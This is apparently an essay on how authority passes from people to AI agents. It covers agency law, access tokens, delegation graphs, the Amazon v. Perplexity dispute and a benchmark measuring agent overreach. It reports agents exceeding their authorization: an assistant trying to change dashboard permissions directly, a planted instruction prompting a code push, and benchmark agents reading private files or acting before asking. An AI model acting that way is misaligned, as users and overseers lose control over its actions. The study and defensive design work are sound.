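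The reply is strongest where asking would take a lot of the user's time. Suppose a policy allows 1,000 actions a month, and the user would object to 20 of them if she looked closely. She notices 18 of those in time and reverses them. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action when they approved everything, so approving all 1,000 by hand would take her more than two hours, and she would probably still approve some that she shouldn't. Whether the policy is good enough then depends on the two mistakes she missed. Losing two promotions would be worth the time saved, but she may not think so if one of the mistakes sent her home address to a stranger.

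Neither study shows how often each kind of mistake happens. Yan's participants had nothing real to lose, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues selected harmful cases deliberately. A better test would randomly assign people to a strict policy or a looser one with an undo option, and let agents work in their real accounts for several months. The researchers would need to review a random sample of actions with each user, because counting complaints would miss mistakes nobody noticed. They should also report irreversible actions separately, since a low average error rate could hide a few serious disclosures or payments.

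The gaps in the looser policy would be tolerable if its users caught nearly all the mistakes that mattered to them. That seems likely for moving mail to the trash. It is much less likely for selling a keyboard, because Robb might have persuaded the buyer to cancel, but the buyer would still have known his address.

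## Why a principal cannot delegate more authority than it holds

The mailbox policies governed one user and one agent. Agents now often hand parts of a job to other agents, so a mistake in the first instruction can affect a whole chain of them. Nobody at any point in the chain can give an agent more authority than they hold. An employee who may not change the company's budget can't authorize her assistant to change it, however clearly she asks.

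An agent's authority comes from the person it acts for. The law firm Stimmel Law describes a principal as the party "from whom such authority derives". If the employee could give the assistant authority over the budget just by asking it to make a change, she could get around the company's restriction.

A person needs authority to grant a permission, but doesn't always need authority to do the permitted act. A security administrator, for example, may give a colleague access to salary files that she isn't allowed to open herself. The company owns the files and has put her in charge of deciding who reads them, so the colleague's authority comes from the company.

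### Two maxims and the rules behind them

Lawyers express this limit with the Latin maxim *nemo dat quod non habet*, "no one gives what they do not have". It applies mainly in property law, where a thief who sells a bicycle normally gives the buyer no ownership of it. Another maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, means that a delegate may not delegate further without permission.

Suppose the mailbox user lets her assistant read messages but not send them. By the first maxim, the assistant can't authorize a translation program to send messages, because it has no authority to send them itself. Letting the program read messages is consistent with the first maxim, but the second forbids it unless the user has agreed. She may have chosen the assistant for its privacy terms, but she didn't choose the translation program.

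The American Law Institute's Restatement treats the second maxim as a default. Under section 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. The subagent then acts for both the agent and the original principal, and the agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Since a program can't legally be an agent, these rules apply to AI agents only by analogy.

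Under section 3.04, an individual can act through an agent only if she would have the capacity to act in person when the agent acts. Someone who can no longer manage her affairs therefore can't appoint her nephew to manage them for her. However, section 3.08 lets a person who still has capacity sign a document that keeps her agent's authority in effect after she loses capacity. The nephew could then sell a house that his aunt can no longer sell herself, but his authority still comes from a decision she made while she had capacity.

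The agent's own capacity matters much less, because under section 3.05 almost anyone can serve as an agent. A 16-year-old shop assistant can sell a $2,000 television for the shop, even though a contract to buy one for herself might not bind her.

Some authority can't be passed on. A student may sit an exam but can't authorize someone else to sit it for her. In American companies, a shareholder can appoint a proxy to vote her shares, but a director generally can't appoint one to vote at a board meeting. Under section 3.04, if an agent performs an act that can't be delegated, the principal hasn't performed it. If an AI agent clicks through a compulsory safety course for an employee, she hasn't taken the course, even if the system issues a certificate in her name.

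### The intersection rule

Let $P$ be the set of actions the principal may have someone take for her, $G_1$ the actions she has granted to the agent, and $T_1$ the actions the current task covers. The agent may take only the actions in all three sets:

$$A_1 = P \cap G_1 \cap T_1.$$

If the agent uses a subagent, let $D_1$ be the actions that the principal allows it to pass on. With $G_2$ and $T_2$ for the agent's own grant and the subtask, the subagent may take the actions in

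$$A_2 = A_1 \cap D_1 \cap G_2 \cap T_2.$$

The factor $A_1$ expresses the first maxim, and $D_1$ expresses the second. An intersection is a subset of each set that forms it, so $A_2 \subseteq A_1 \subseteq P$, and the same holds for a chain of any length.

For example, a project manager tells her agent that it may manage all the project's files and email her colleagues, but nobody outside the company. Other agents may help with the files, but only this one may send mail for her. She then asks it to update a report from the budget, correct any wrong figures, and send the report to everyone on the project, including a client. Company policy lets only the finance team edit the budget.

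The agent asks a subagent to take the latest totals from the budget, correct any errors there, and tell her colleagues about them.

| | Read report | Edit report | Delete report | Read budget | Edit budget | Email colleagues | Email client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager may ($P$) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| She granted ($G_1$) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
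| Her task covers ($T_1$) | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **The agent may** ($A_1$) | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| It may pass on ($D_1$) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| It granted ($G_2$) | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| The subtask covers ($T_2$) | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| **The subagent may** ($A_2$) | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |

The agent may not edit the budget because the manager had no authority over it to give, even though her instructions cover the edit and the task calls for it. The agent may email her colleagues, but its subagent may not, because the manager didn't let the agent pass that right on.

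### When a service account replaces the user's rights

A company can easily break this rule by accident if it gives its assistant a service account (a login that belongs to a program) with enough rights to help everyone. The software then checks each action against the service account's rights and never checks $P$. An account that serves 200 employees needs every right that any of them might use, so each employee can potentially use all of those rights through the assistant, which has become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

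*A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product developer Vivek Vuppala in Biometric Update, describes his team's test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. If such an assistant uses an administrator's account, the change looks legitimate, and the log shows the service account but not who wanted the access or who approved it.

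Vuppala proposes that the employee delegate to the assistant only the authority she has, which is the right to request access. The assistant may submit one request for one dashboard under her account, and that authority expires if it goes unused. Someone with authority over the dashboard must approve the request before a separate program changes the permissions, and the assistant never holds that program's credentials. His evidence is one test and a hypothetical workflow, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

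A service account is sometimes appropriate. For example, a nightly payroll program acts for the company and may need rights that no single employee has. This becomes a problem when an employee's request can control how the program uses those rights.

### Macaroons

A macaroon is an access token whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove them. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues proposed the design for cloud services in *Macaroons* (2014). Each restriction, which they call a caveat, states a condition, such as "read only", that the service checks whenever someone uses the token.

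The design relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work out the key from the code. The service starts with a secret key $K$ and an identifier, and each added caveat $c_i$ produces a new signature:

$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{id}), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

The token contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the latest signature. A holder with $s_2$ can use it as the key to add a third caveat. She would need $s_1$ to remove the second caveat, and she can't compute $s_1$ from $s_2$. The service knows $K$, so it can recompute the whole chain. It accepts the token only if the last signature matches and every caveat is true of the request.

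In Birgisson and colleagues' main example, a storage service gives an online forum a token, called a macaroon, for reading and writing blocks 100 to 500 of its data until a set time. To let a user named Bob read one block, the forum adds caveats that limit the token to block 235, allow only reading, and require proof from a login service that the user is Bob. The forum can do this without contacting the storage service. If Bob adds a caveat that allows blocks 100 to 500, he gains no access, because the caveat about block 235 still applies.

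Macaroons therefore enforce the first maxim well, provided the original token didn't exceed the principal's authority. They don't enforce the second by default, since anyone who holds a macaroon can give away a copy. A caveat like the one about Bob can limit who uses the copy, but someone has to add it. Also, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires $K$. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a formal standard among the reasons not to use macaroons.

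### Token exchange and detailed requests

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies an OAuth extension for passing authority between programs. A program presents a token it has received and gets a new one for use with another service. With impersonation, the new token names only the user, so the receiving service can't distinguish the program from her. With delegation, the token names the user as the subject and the program as the "actor", so a mail service could let her delete a message but refuse the same request from her agent.

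A token can also contain a "may_act" field that names who may act for the user. The authorization server can check this field for the permission that the second maxim requires.

The standard is better at recording a delegation than at limiting it. It suggests, but doesn't require, restricting the new token's scope to reduce abuse. If several programs have acted in turn, the token can list them all, but the receiving service must consider only the user and the current actor when it decides on access. The standard also doesn't guarantee that revoking the original token will revoke the new one. A subagent could therefore keep access after the authority behind it has ended, although a short lifetime, such as the one minute in one of the standard's examples, limits the problem.

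*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft specification, is meant to make these records consistent across organizations. It defines delegation as letting another party exercise "a subset of the principal's rights", which is the first maxim in engineering terms. Each organization still has to decide who may act for whom, and a server that reissues a token doesn't independently authenticate the earlier actors listed in it.

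Limiting a delegation also requires a precise description of what it covers. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell define a format that lets a program ask to pay €45 to a particular merchant instead of asking for access to payments in general. A single entry that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" requests all four combinations, so a program that needs only to read contacts and change photos must send two entries.

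To enforce the intersection rule, a server must also be able to tell whether one grant falls within another ($A_2 \subseteq A_1$). Lodderstedt and colleagues note that no standard method exists for comparing two arbitrary requests. "Write" may include "read" in one service but not in another, so the designers of each service have to define the comparison themselves.

### A live record of delegations

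Ibrahim and Li propose keeping a current graph of who has delegated to whom and checking it at every request. An agent may open a document only if a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may open that document. The agent must also have an active session in the part of the organization the document belongs to. Each delegation can carry conditions, such as an expiry time. A depth limit $K$ controls onward delegation, and $K=0$ forbids it. If the person loses access or revokes the delegation, the agent loses access unless another valid chain supports it.

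In one example, a programmer named Alice delegates to a planning agent. The planner lets one subagent read documents and another change the code repository. A design document contains a planted instruction to push the repository's contents to production. The reading subagent can't do this because it holds no repository rights, but it might still recommend the push to the planner, which could assign it to the coding subagent. The chain of authority would then be valid even though a stranger had prompted the push.

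Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their system grants an agent access, a valid delegation chain starts with a person who has that access. The proof covers $P$, but whether an action was within the grant depends on the conditions someone attached to each link. Like the OAuth standards, their framework leaves each field to define which scopes are narrower than others.

Speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. In tests on synthetic data, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds even with about 786,000 recorded relations. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without delegation, because a few checks in the larger graphs were slow.

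### Power without permission

Dana's order for the $900 printer went beyond what her company had authorized her to do, but not beyond what the company could have done itself. The order still bound the company through apparent authority, one of the legal rules that seem to let people give more than they have.

Good-faith purchase is a harder case. Suppose a woman leaves her watch for repair with a jeweler who also sells used watches, and he sells it to a customer who suspects nothing. Under section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for American sales law, the customer normally becomes the owner, so the jeweler has transferred ownership he never had.

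The statute gave the dealer the power to transfer the woman's ownership of the watch to his customer, even though she had not given him permission to sell it. He still wronged her, and she can sue him for the loss. The statute places the risk on her because she chose to leave the watch with someone who sells watches. But the customer gets only the rights of whoever left the watch with the dealer, so if a thief left it there, the true owner can take it back.

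An agent can also rightfully do something its principal may not do. Companies generally may not appear in American courts without a lawyer, so a company's lawyer does what the company may not do itself. But she needs permission from both her client and the authority that licensed her, and the client can give only its own. A similar issue arises when a user allows an agent to visit a website but the site's owner refuses.

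### Combining rights from two principals

Suppose a sales manager may read the customer list, a press officer may email journalists, and one assistant works for both. Their company has given neither of them both rights, but if the assistant combines them, it can send the customer list to a journalist. Each step would pass Ibrahim and Li's test, which requires only that each access be on behalf of someone authorized to make it.

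Neither employee gave the assistant more than she had. The mistake was to use one principal's rights for the other's task. Section 8.05 of the Restatement forbids a human agent to use a principal's property or confidential information for a third party's purposes. If $A_i$ is what the assistant may do for principal $i$, a check on that principal's task should require

$$a \in A_i \qquad \text{and not merely} \qquad a \in \bigcup_j A_j.$$

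Tymshare's operating system made the second kind of check on its compiler.

Even when the system checks each action against the right principal's permissions, the assistant can reveal what it remembers from working for someone else. It might read the customer list for the sales manager on Monday and quote from it in an email it writes for the press officer on Tuesday. Writing the email doesn't require access to the list, so the system has no request to refuse. Keeping a separate memory for each principal would help, as would tracking confidential data after an agent has read it.

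Sometimes two people can authorize together what neither could authorize alone. Suppose a company requires two directors to approve any payment above $50,000. Once both approve, their agent may make the payment. The Restatement recognizes such "coprincipals" in section 3.16, and Ibrahim and Li include a similar form of group delegation. This is consistent with the intersection rule because the company gave the authority to the two directors acting together, so $P$ is what they may do as a pair. The sales manager and the press officer can't create joint authority of this kind by agreeing to share their rights. The company may have separated those rights to keep the customer list away from journalists.

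## Amazon v. Perplexity, where the user consents and the site owner refuses

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser includes an agent that can shop, have been in court since November 2025 over whether an agent may shop on a website when the customer wants it there and the site's owner doesn't. The customer controls her account and her money, while the owner controls the servers. This makes it less clear what the agent may do than when two directors must both approve a payment and either can stop it.

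### Facebook v. Power Ventures

The precedent that most favors site owners is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts together. Facebook users gave it their logins, and it caused messages to be sent through Facebook. Facebook sent the company a letter demanding that it stop, but Power Ventures continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users shared their logins voluntarily, and that access that continues after such a letter is unauthorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

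The court compared the situation to a safe-deposit box. Someone lends a friend the key to her box, but he turns up at the bank with a shotgun and the bank bans him. He now needs permission from her, because she controls the box, and from the bank, because it controls the building. If $U$ is the set of actions the user allows an agent to take and $O$ is the set the owner allows it to take, the agent may take only the actions in

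$$A = U \cap O.$$

Neither the user's permission nor the site owner's overrides the other. A user can't give an agent access to a site whose owner has banned it, and an owner can't authorize an agent to spend a customer's money without the customer's agreement.

In the same opinion, the court held that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself for liability under the CFAA. It ruled against Power Ventures because Facebook had told the company directly to stay out.

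### How Comet's Assistant shops

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon.

1. Her browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers analyze the screenshot and send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
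4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, which sends any resulting request to Amazon.

The steps repeat until the Assistant finishes. The appeals court concluded that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). Perplexity therefore helps choose the clicks, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

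Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon said such a string would have let it block the Assistant.

### An injunction that never took effect

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer sent a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accusing Perplexity of using agents "to covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites. Amazon sued four days later. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon mainly accused Perplexity of committing computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person.

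On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with users' permission but without Amazon's authorization, as The Decoder's *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* reported. As in *Power Ventures*, the users' permission didn't make up for the site owner's refusal. But she regarded the case as close, according to the law firm WSGR.

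The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, and a three-judge panel vacated it on August 4. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

### Who entered Amazon's computers

To win under the CFAA, Amazon must prove, among other things, that Perplexity accessed its computers, that the access was unauthorized, and that it caused a loss of at least $5,000. The panel considered only the first in detail, relying on *Van Buren*'s definition of access as entering a computer system or part of one.

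Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so Perplexity had not entered Amazon's system directly. The panel then asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to enter it. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person, and the panel held that the Assistant is a tool, "however advanced". The panel concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not access Amazon merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

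Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't establish who was using it. The word "whoever" covers companies too, so it could have been the user or Perplexity. Amazon's lawyers argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they told the Assistant how to navigate the store. The panel favored the view that the user entered the store and Perplexity only gave directions, like a friend on the phone telling a driver where to turn in a parking garage. Its main reason was that the connection to Amazon came from the user's computer.

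The rule of lenity, which favors defendants when the meaning of a criminal statute is in doubt, supported the same conclusion. The CFAA's words have the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity's access was illegal, the customers who helped it gain access might be criminals too, and the panel doubted that Congress had intended that.

The panel's reasoning on California's computer crime law is less convincing. That law also covers a person who causes someone else's computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include "causing input to" a computer. An instruction from Perplexity's servers to click a button seems to cause input to Amazon's computers. The panel accepted that this definition might be broader, but said the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. It is hard to see why the user and Perplexity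 could not both have caused the access.

### Why the ruling leaves the conflict of permissions open

Amazon was unlikely to prove access, so the panel didn't need to decide whether any access was authorized. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists authorization and the $5,000 loss among the questions the panel didn't reach. The three decisions compare as follows.

| Decision | Who accessed the site? | Can the user's consent override the owner's refusal? |
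|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures*, 2016 | Power Ventures | No |
| Judge Chesney, March 2026 | Perplexity | No |
| Ninth Circuit panel, August 2026 | The user | Not decided |

The panel could therefore reach its result without overruling *Power Ventures*. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the earlier court focused on authorization and assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's servers. The panel also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a lower-court case about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users. The panel acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data passively.

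"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the panel wrote, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The panel left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as tort law, and whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as accessing a site itself. The panel added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

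The ruling protects Perplexity from one kind of claim, at an early stage of the lawsuit, on the facts then before the court. It therefore does not establish that an agent may access whatever its user may access.

### What the customer has to delegate

Perplexity's best argument is that a customer delegates only what her account already allows. She may search for kettles, compare them and buy one, and she asks the Assistant to do only that. Perplexity argued in its appeal brief that the agent acts no differently from a person visiting the store with a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It also compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a saved address, which few would say requires Amazon's permission.

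Kerr's rule for borrowed passwords supports this argument because it treats someone acting for the account holder as authorized. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* criticizes Judge Chesney's decision for not asking whether an agent should count as a browser or as a human assistant with delegated authority. Either comparison would help Perplexity, though an owner can also turn away a human assistant.

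Amazon's best reply is that it gave permission to the customer herself, and on conditions. Perplexity treats that permission as covering acts, such as buying a kettle, which she may carry out however she likes. Amazon treats it as also covering the means, so that she may buy a kettle by hand but not through an agent that doesn't identify itself. A gym can similarly let a member use its pool without letting her send her cousin in her place. If Amazon is right, the customer never had the permission she tried to pass on, and the principle that nobody can delegate more authority than they hold counts against Perplexity.

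Having an account does not by itself settle which kind of permission it carries. If a site's owner has never mentioned agents, it is reasonable to assume that customers may use ordinary software to do ordinary things. That assumption is hard to maintain here because Amazon refused before Comet's release and again in its letter. In the ordinary sense of the word, the customer has authorized the Assistant to shop, but Amazon has not.

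Perplexity has a stronger argument about which refusals the law should enforce. Here it helps to separate, as Grimmelmann does, what an owner has actually consented to from what courts should treat her as having consented to. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, sees good reasons on both sides. Server owners need to be able to refuse access to stop hostile attacks, but they will claim more control than they need. If every refusal had legal force, people might have to check that they had permission for each site they visited.

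An owner's reasons for refusing could help courts decide. A risk to customers' passwords is a better reason for a legal ban than wanting customers to see the store's own recommendations. The panel that reviewed the injunction found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. According to SCC Online, it thought customers who had a worse shopping experience would blame the Assistant they had chosen, and that Amazon had offered only limited evidence about security risks.

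### The same purchase through another computer

Critics can fairly object that the result depends too much on how Perplexity built its product. Suppose Perplexity ran the browser in its own data center and logged in to the customer's account from there. The customer would make the same request and receive the same kettle, and Amazon would object just as strongly. But Perplexity's servers would then contact Amazon's directly, and the panel had relied on the absence of direct contact. Ropes & Gray warn that a different architecture might lead to a different result, and WSGR advise developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use.

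The location of the browser is a poor guide to whose permission the agent needs, but the distinction has some merit. A browser in Perplexity's data center could give one company many customers' login details, whereas Perplexity told the court that login data never reached its servers, according to MLex's *Perplexity AI says it never obtained Amazon's data* (2025). Developers can also find out in advance which computer will contact a site. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in the appeal, considers the ruling technically as well as legally correct.

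Goldman expects later courts to examine how much a provider helps its users, and to treat the provider as the actor once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line". He points to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce concert tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers operated the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG.

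A company might also be liable for someone else's access. Ryanair sued Booking Holdings over data taken from a login-protected part of its website, and Booking argued that the CFAA covers only the party that performs the access. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, the court held that a party that directs, induces or controls another's violation may be liable too. A jury accepted this theory against Booking.com, but the judge later set the verdict aside because Ryanair had not met the $5,000 loss requirement. The open question would remain for Amazon under this theory, since it would first have to show that the customer's own access was a violation.

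Amazon has since tried to change the facts the panel relied on. On September 21, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). If employees used the Assistant on Amazon themselves, they would be the users, and the panel's reasoning would count against Perplexity.

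The judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, Eslinger (2026) reported on December 1 in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the order doesn't mean Perplexity broke the law. If the evidence shows that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon when customers use those devices, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity from these claims, even though the customers have given the same consent.

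### The block on Muse

If Amazon can recognize an agent, it doesn't need to win in court to keep it out. In September 2026, Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse, the assistant that had sold Matt Robb's keyboard. Meta declined, and on September 20 Amazon began blocking Muse from its store. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a popup saying that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and that customers had agreed to those conditions.

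According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalized parts of the store. When Meta launched Muse, it said that people's passwords and payment methods go into secure storage and that the agent can't see them. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is imperfect, because a delivery app advertises the restaurant to the public, while Muse acts for a customer who already has an Amazon account.

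The block combines a technical barrier with a contract. Customers can argue that Amazon's terms are unreasonable, but they can't easily argue that Amazon has agreed to let Muse in. In Hohfeld's terms, a ruling that agents don't violate the CFAA would give customers at most a privilege to send an agent, but it wouldn't impose a duty on Amazon to admit or serve that agent.

The customer can still authorize Muse to spend her money, but if Amazon's terms are valid and exclude agents, she breaches her contract with Amazon by sending it. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users, since the panel treated them as the ones who access the store. There is some precedent for contract claims succeeding where the CFAA fails. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, after the lower court found that hiQ had breached the user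 agreement. But hiQ was a business that collected data on a large scale, while a shopper who sends an agent to buy a kettle would probably cause too little loss to be worth suing. Amazon could close her account instead.

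## Whether current agents stay within their authorization when access allows more

Amazon's block on Muse works whether or not the agent respects Amazon's terms. But if a user tells her assistant to compare laptops and not buy one, and its token also allows ordering, her limit holds only if the assistant obeys it. In 2026, several research groups measured how often current agents obey such limits.

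AuthorizationBench comes closest to this question. It is the set of tests that Zhang and colleagues built around cases like the mailbox assistant's.

### A contract for each task

Zhang and colleagues describe each task with an authorization contract,

$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O}).$$

$I$ is the principal's instruction in everyday language. $\mathcal{C}$ lists the outcomes that each count as completing the task. $\mathcal{O}$ lists the actions the agent is not authorized to take, and a run that includes any of them counts as overstepping. For instruction A, $I$ would be the request for suggestions, $\mathcal{C}$ a finished list of suggestions, and $\mathcal{O}$ archiving or deleting a message. The agent sees only the instruction and its surroundings.

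The researchers began the contracts with 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, collected from forums, social media, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They made another 242 tasks by changing one feature of an existing task at a time. For example, they might move a task from office work to healthcare, or change what tempts the agent to overstep or whether the unauthorized act causes direct harm, such as a financial loss.

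They call these temptations pressures and distinguish 14 kinds. Twelve are ordinary, such as a vague instruction, an outdated one, an urgent item next to the one the user asked about, or a permitted procedure that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The other two are malicious. One is text from a third party that orders the unauthorized action, and the other is a forged policy or approval that makes the action look authorized.

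The agents worked in a sandbox with simulated services, where they could take the unauthorized actions but also had a permitted way to finish. A language model played the user. It replied only when the agent contacted it, refused any unauthorized action the agent proposed, and never volunteered which actions were off limits.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 on 286 tasks. Each model attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through a problem before acting. The researchers ran each combination in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and returns their results, for a total of $286 \times 4 \times 2 \times 3 = 6{,}864$ runs.

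### Results from 6,864 runs

Agents overstepped their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both in high-effort runs in OpenAI's harness. Average rates were similar across the three harnesses, between 18.1% and 19.7%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate varied more, from about 14% in two of them to 18.9% in Anthropic's.

| | Stayed within authorization | Overstepped |
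|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 5,118 | 1,209 |
| Did not complete it | 431 | 106 |

Agents acted outside their authorization in 19.1% of runs that completed the task and 19.7% of runs that did not, so task completion does not indicate whether an agent kept to its instructions. In one unfinished run, the user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for a target figure from its workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

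Zhang and colleagues also compared runs under different conditions. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect.

| What differed | Out-of-authorization rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low 19.3%, high 19.1% | 0.77 |
| Direct harm from the unauthorized act | With 17.9%, without 20.8% | 0.12 |
| Pressure on the agent | Malicious 17.6%, ordinary 23.5% | 0.002 |
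| Contact with the user before completion | With 14.0%, without 21.6% | Below 0.001 |

The overall result for reasoning effort doesn't show that two models changed in opposite directions. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes remained statistically significant after correction for testing four models. More reasoning can help a model notice a limit, but presumably it can also help the model find reasons to do more than the user asked.

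The researchers compared 91 pairs of tasks in which the same unauthorized act was harmful in one version and harmless in the other. They found no clear difference in overstepping, although they can't rule out a small one. They were right to rely on a more cautious statistical test, because all 24 runs of a task share one scenario. A simpler test that treats every run as independent would have given a p-value of 0.002. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all overstepping, which an evaluation that measured only damage would have missed.

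In the 87 pairs used to compare pressures, agents overstepped less often when someone was trying to trick them than when the temptation was ordinary. This is probably because developers train models to distrust instructions planted in documents, while an urgent email next to the one the user mentioned doesn't look like an attack. Attackers aren't necessarily the smaller danger, since they can choose the most damaging action and keep trying.

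### Asking the user first

Agents contacted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and they overstepped less often in those runs. This was true for every model, effort level and harness. After adjustment for those three factors and the task's domain, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent had contacted the user (95% confidence interval 25% to 52%).

This is an association, because the agents chose when to ask. A conspicuous limit might both prompt a question and make overstepping easier to avoid, and the adjustment doesn't account for how conspicuous the limit was. Agents that ask more often also don't always overstep less. GLM 5.3 asked in about 30% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%, but GLM overstepped more often (23.7% against 19.6%).

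The timing of the questions is another reason for caution. Agents asked the user something in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped. In 214 of these (68.4%), they asked only after the first unauthorized act, too late to prevent it. In the other 99, they asked something beforehand and overstepped anyway. The published counts don't separate agents that had asked about something else from agents that went ahead after a refusal.

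A researcher could test for a causal effect by making a random half of the agents ask before their first consequential action. The size of any effect would also depend on the user. The simulated user refused every unauthorized proposal, but the participants in Yan's study approved many of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

### How far the result generalizes

Zhang and colleagues overstate the risk in everyday use when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. Every task in the benchmark is based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and includes something that encourages the agent to do so again. Many ordinary requests include nothing like that.

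Other features of the benchmark could make the rate too low. Each contract lists the unauthorized actions in advance, so the benchmark doesn't count violations that aren't listed. Runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so they can't show what happens when an agent works for days, long after receiving its original instruction.

The model Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs. A human reviewer who hadn't seen its verdicts agreed with it on authorization in 97 of 100 runs. In one disputed run, a performer had asked an AI agent to send her show dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The reviewer thought the request for "dates" didn't cover these details, while the model treated them as context.

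The researchers also repeated 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. A single run finished the task without overstepping 75.7% of the time. If every run independently had that chance of success, all three would succeed in about $0.757^3 \approx 43\%$ of cases. The actual figure was 63.6%, so failures cluster in particular combinations of agent and task. An agent that oversteps on a task once is therefore fairly likely to do so again when developers test it.

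### Other definitions of overstepping

According to Zhang and colleagues, some other benchmarks score outcomes rather than whether the agent stayed within what its principal allowed. They include ROGUE, a 2026 benchmark of misaligned behavior during ordinary computer use, in this group. An agent that deleted worthless promotions under instruction A could pass such a test.

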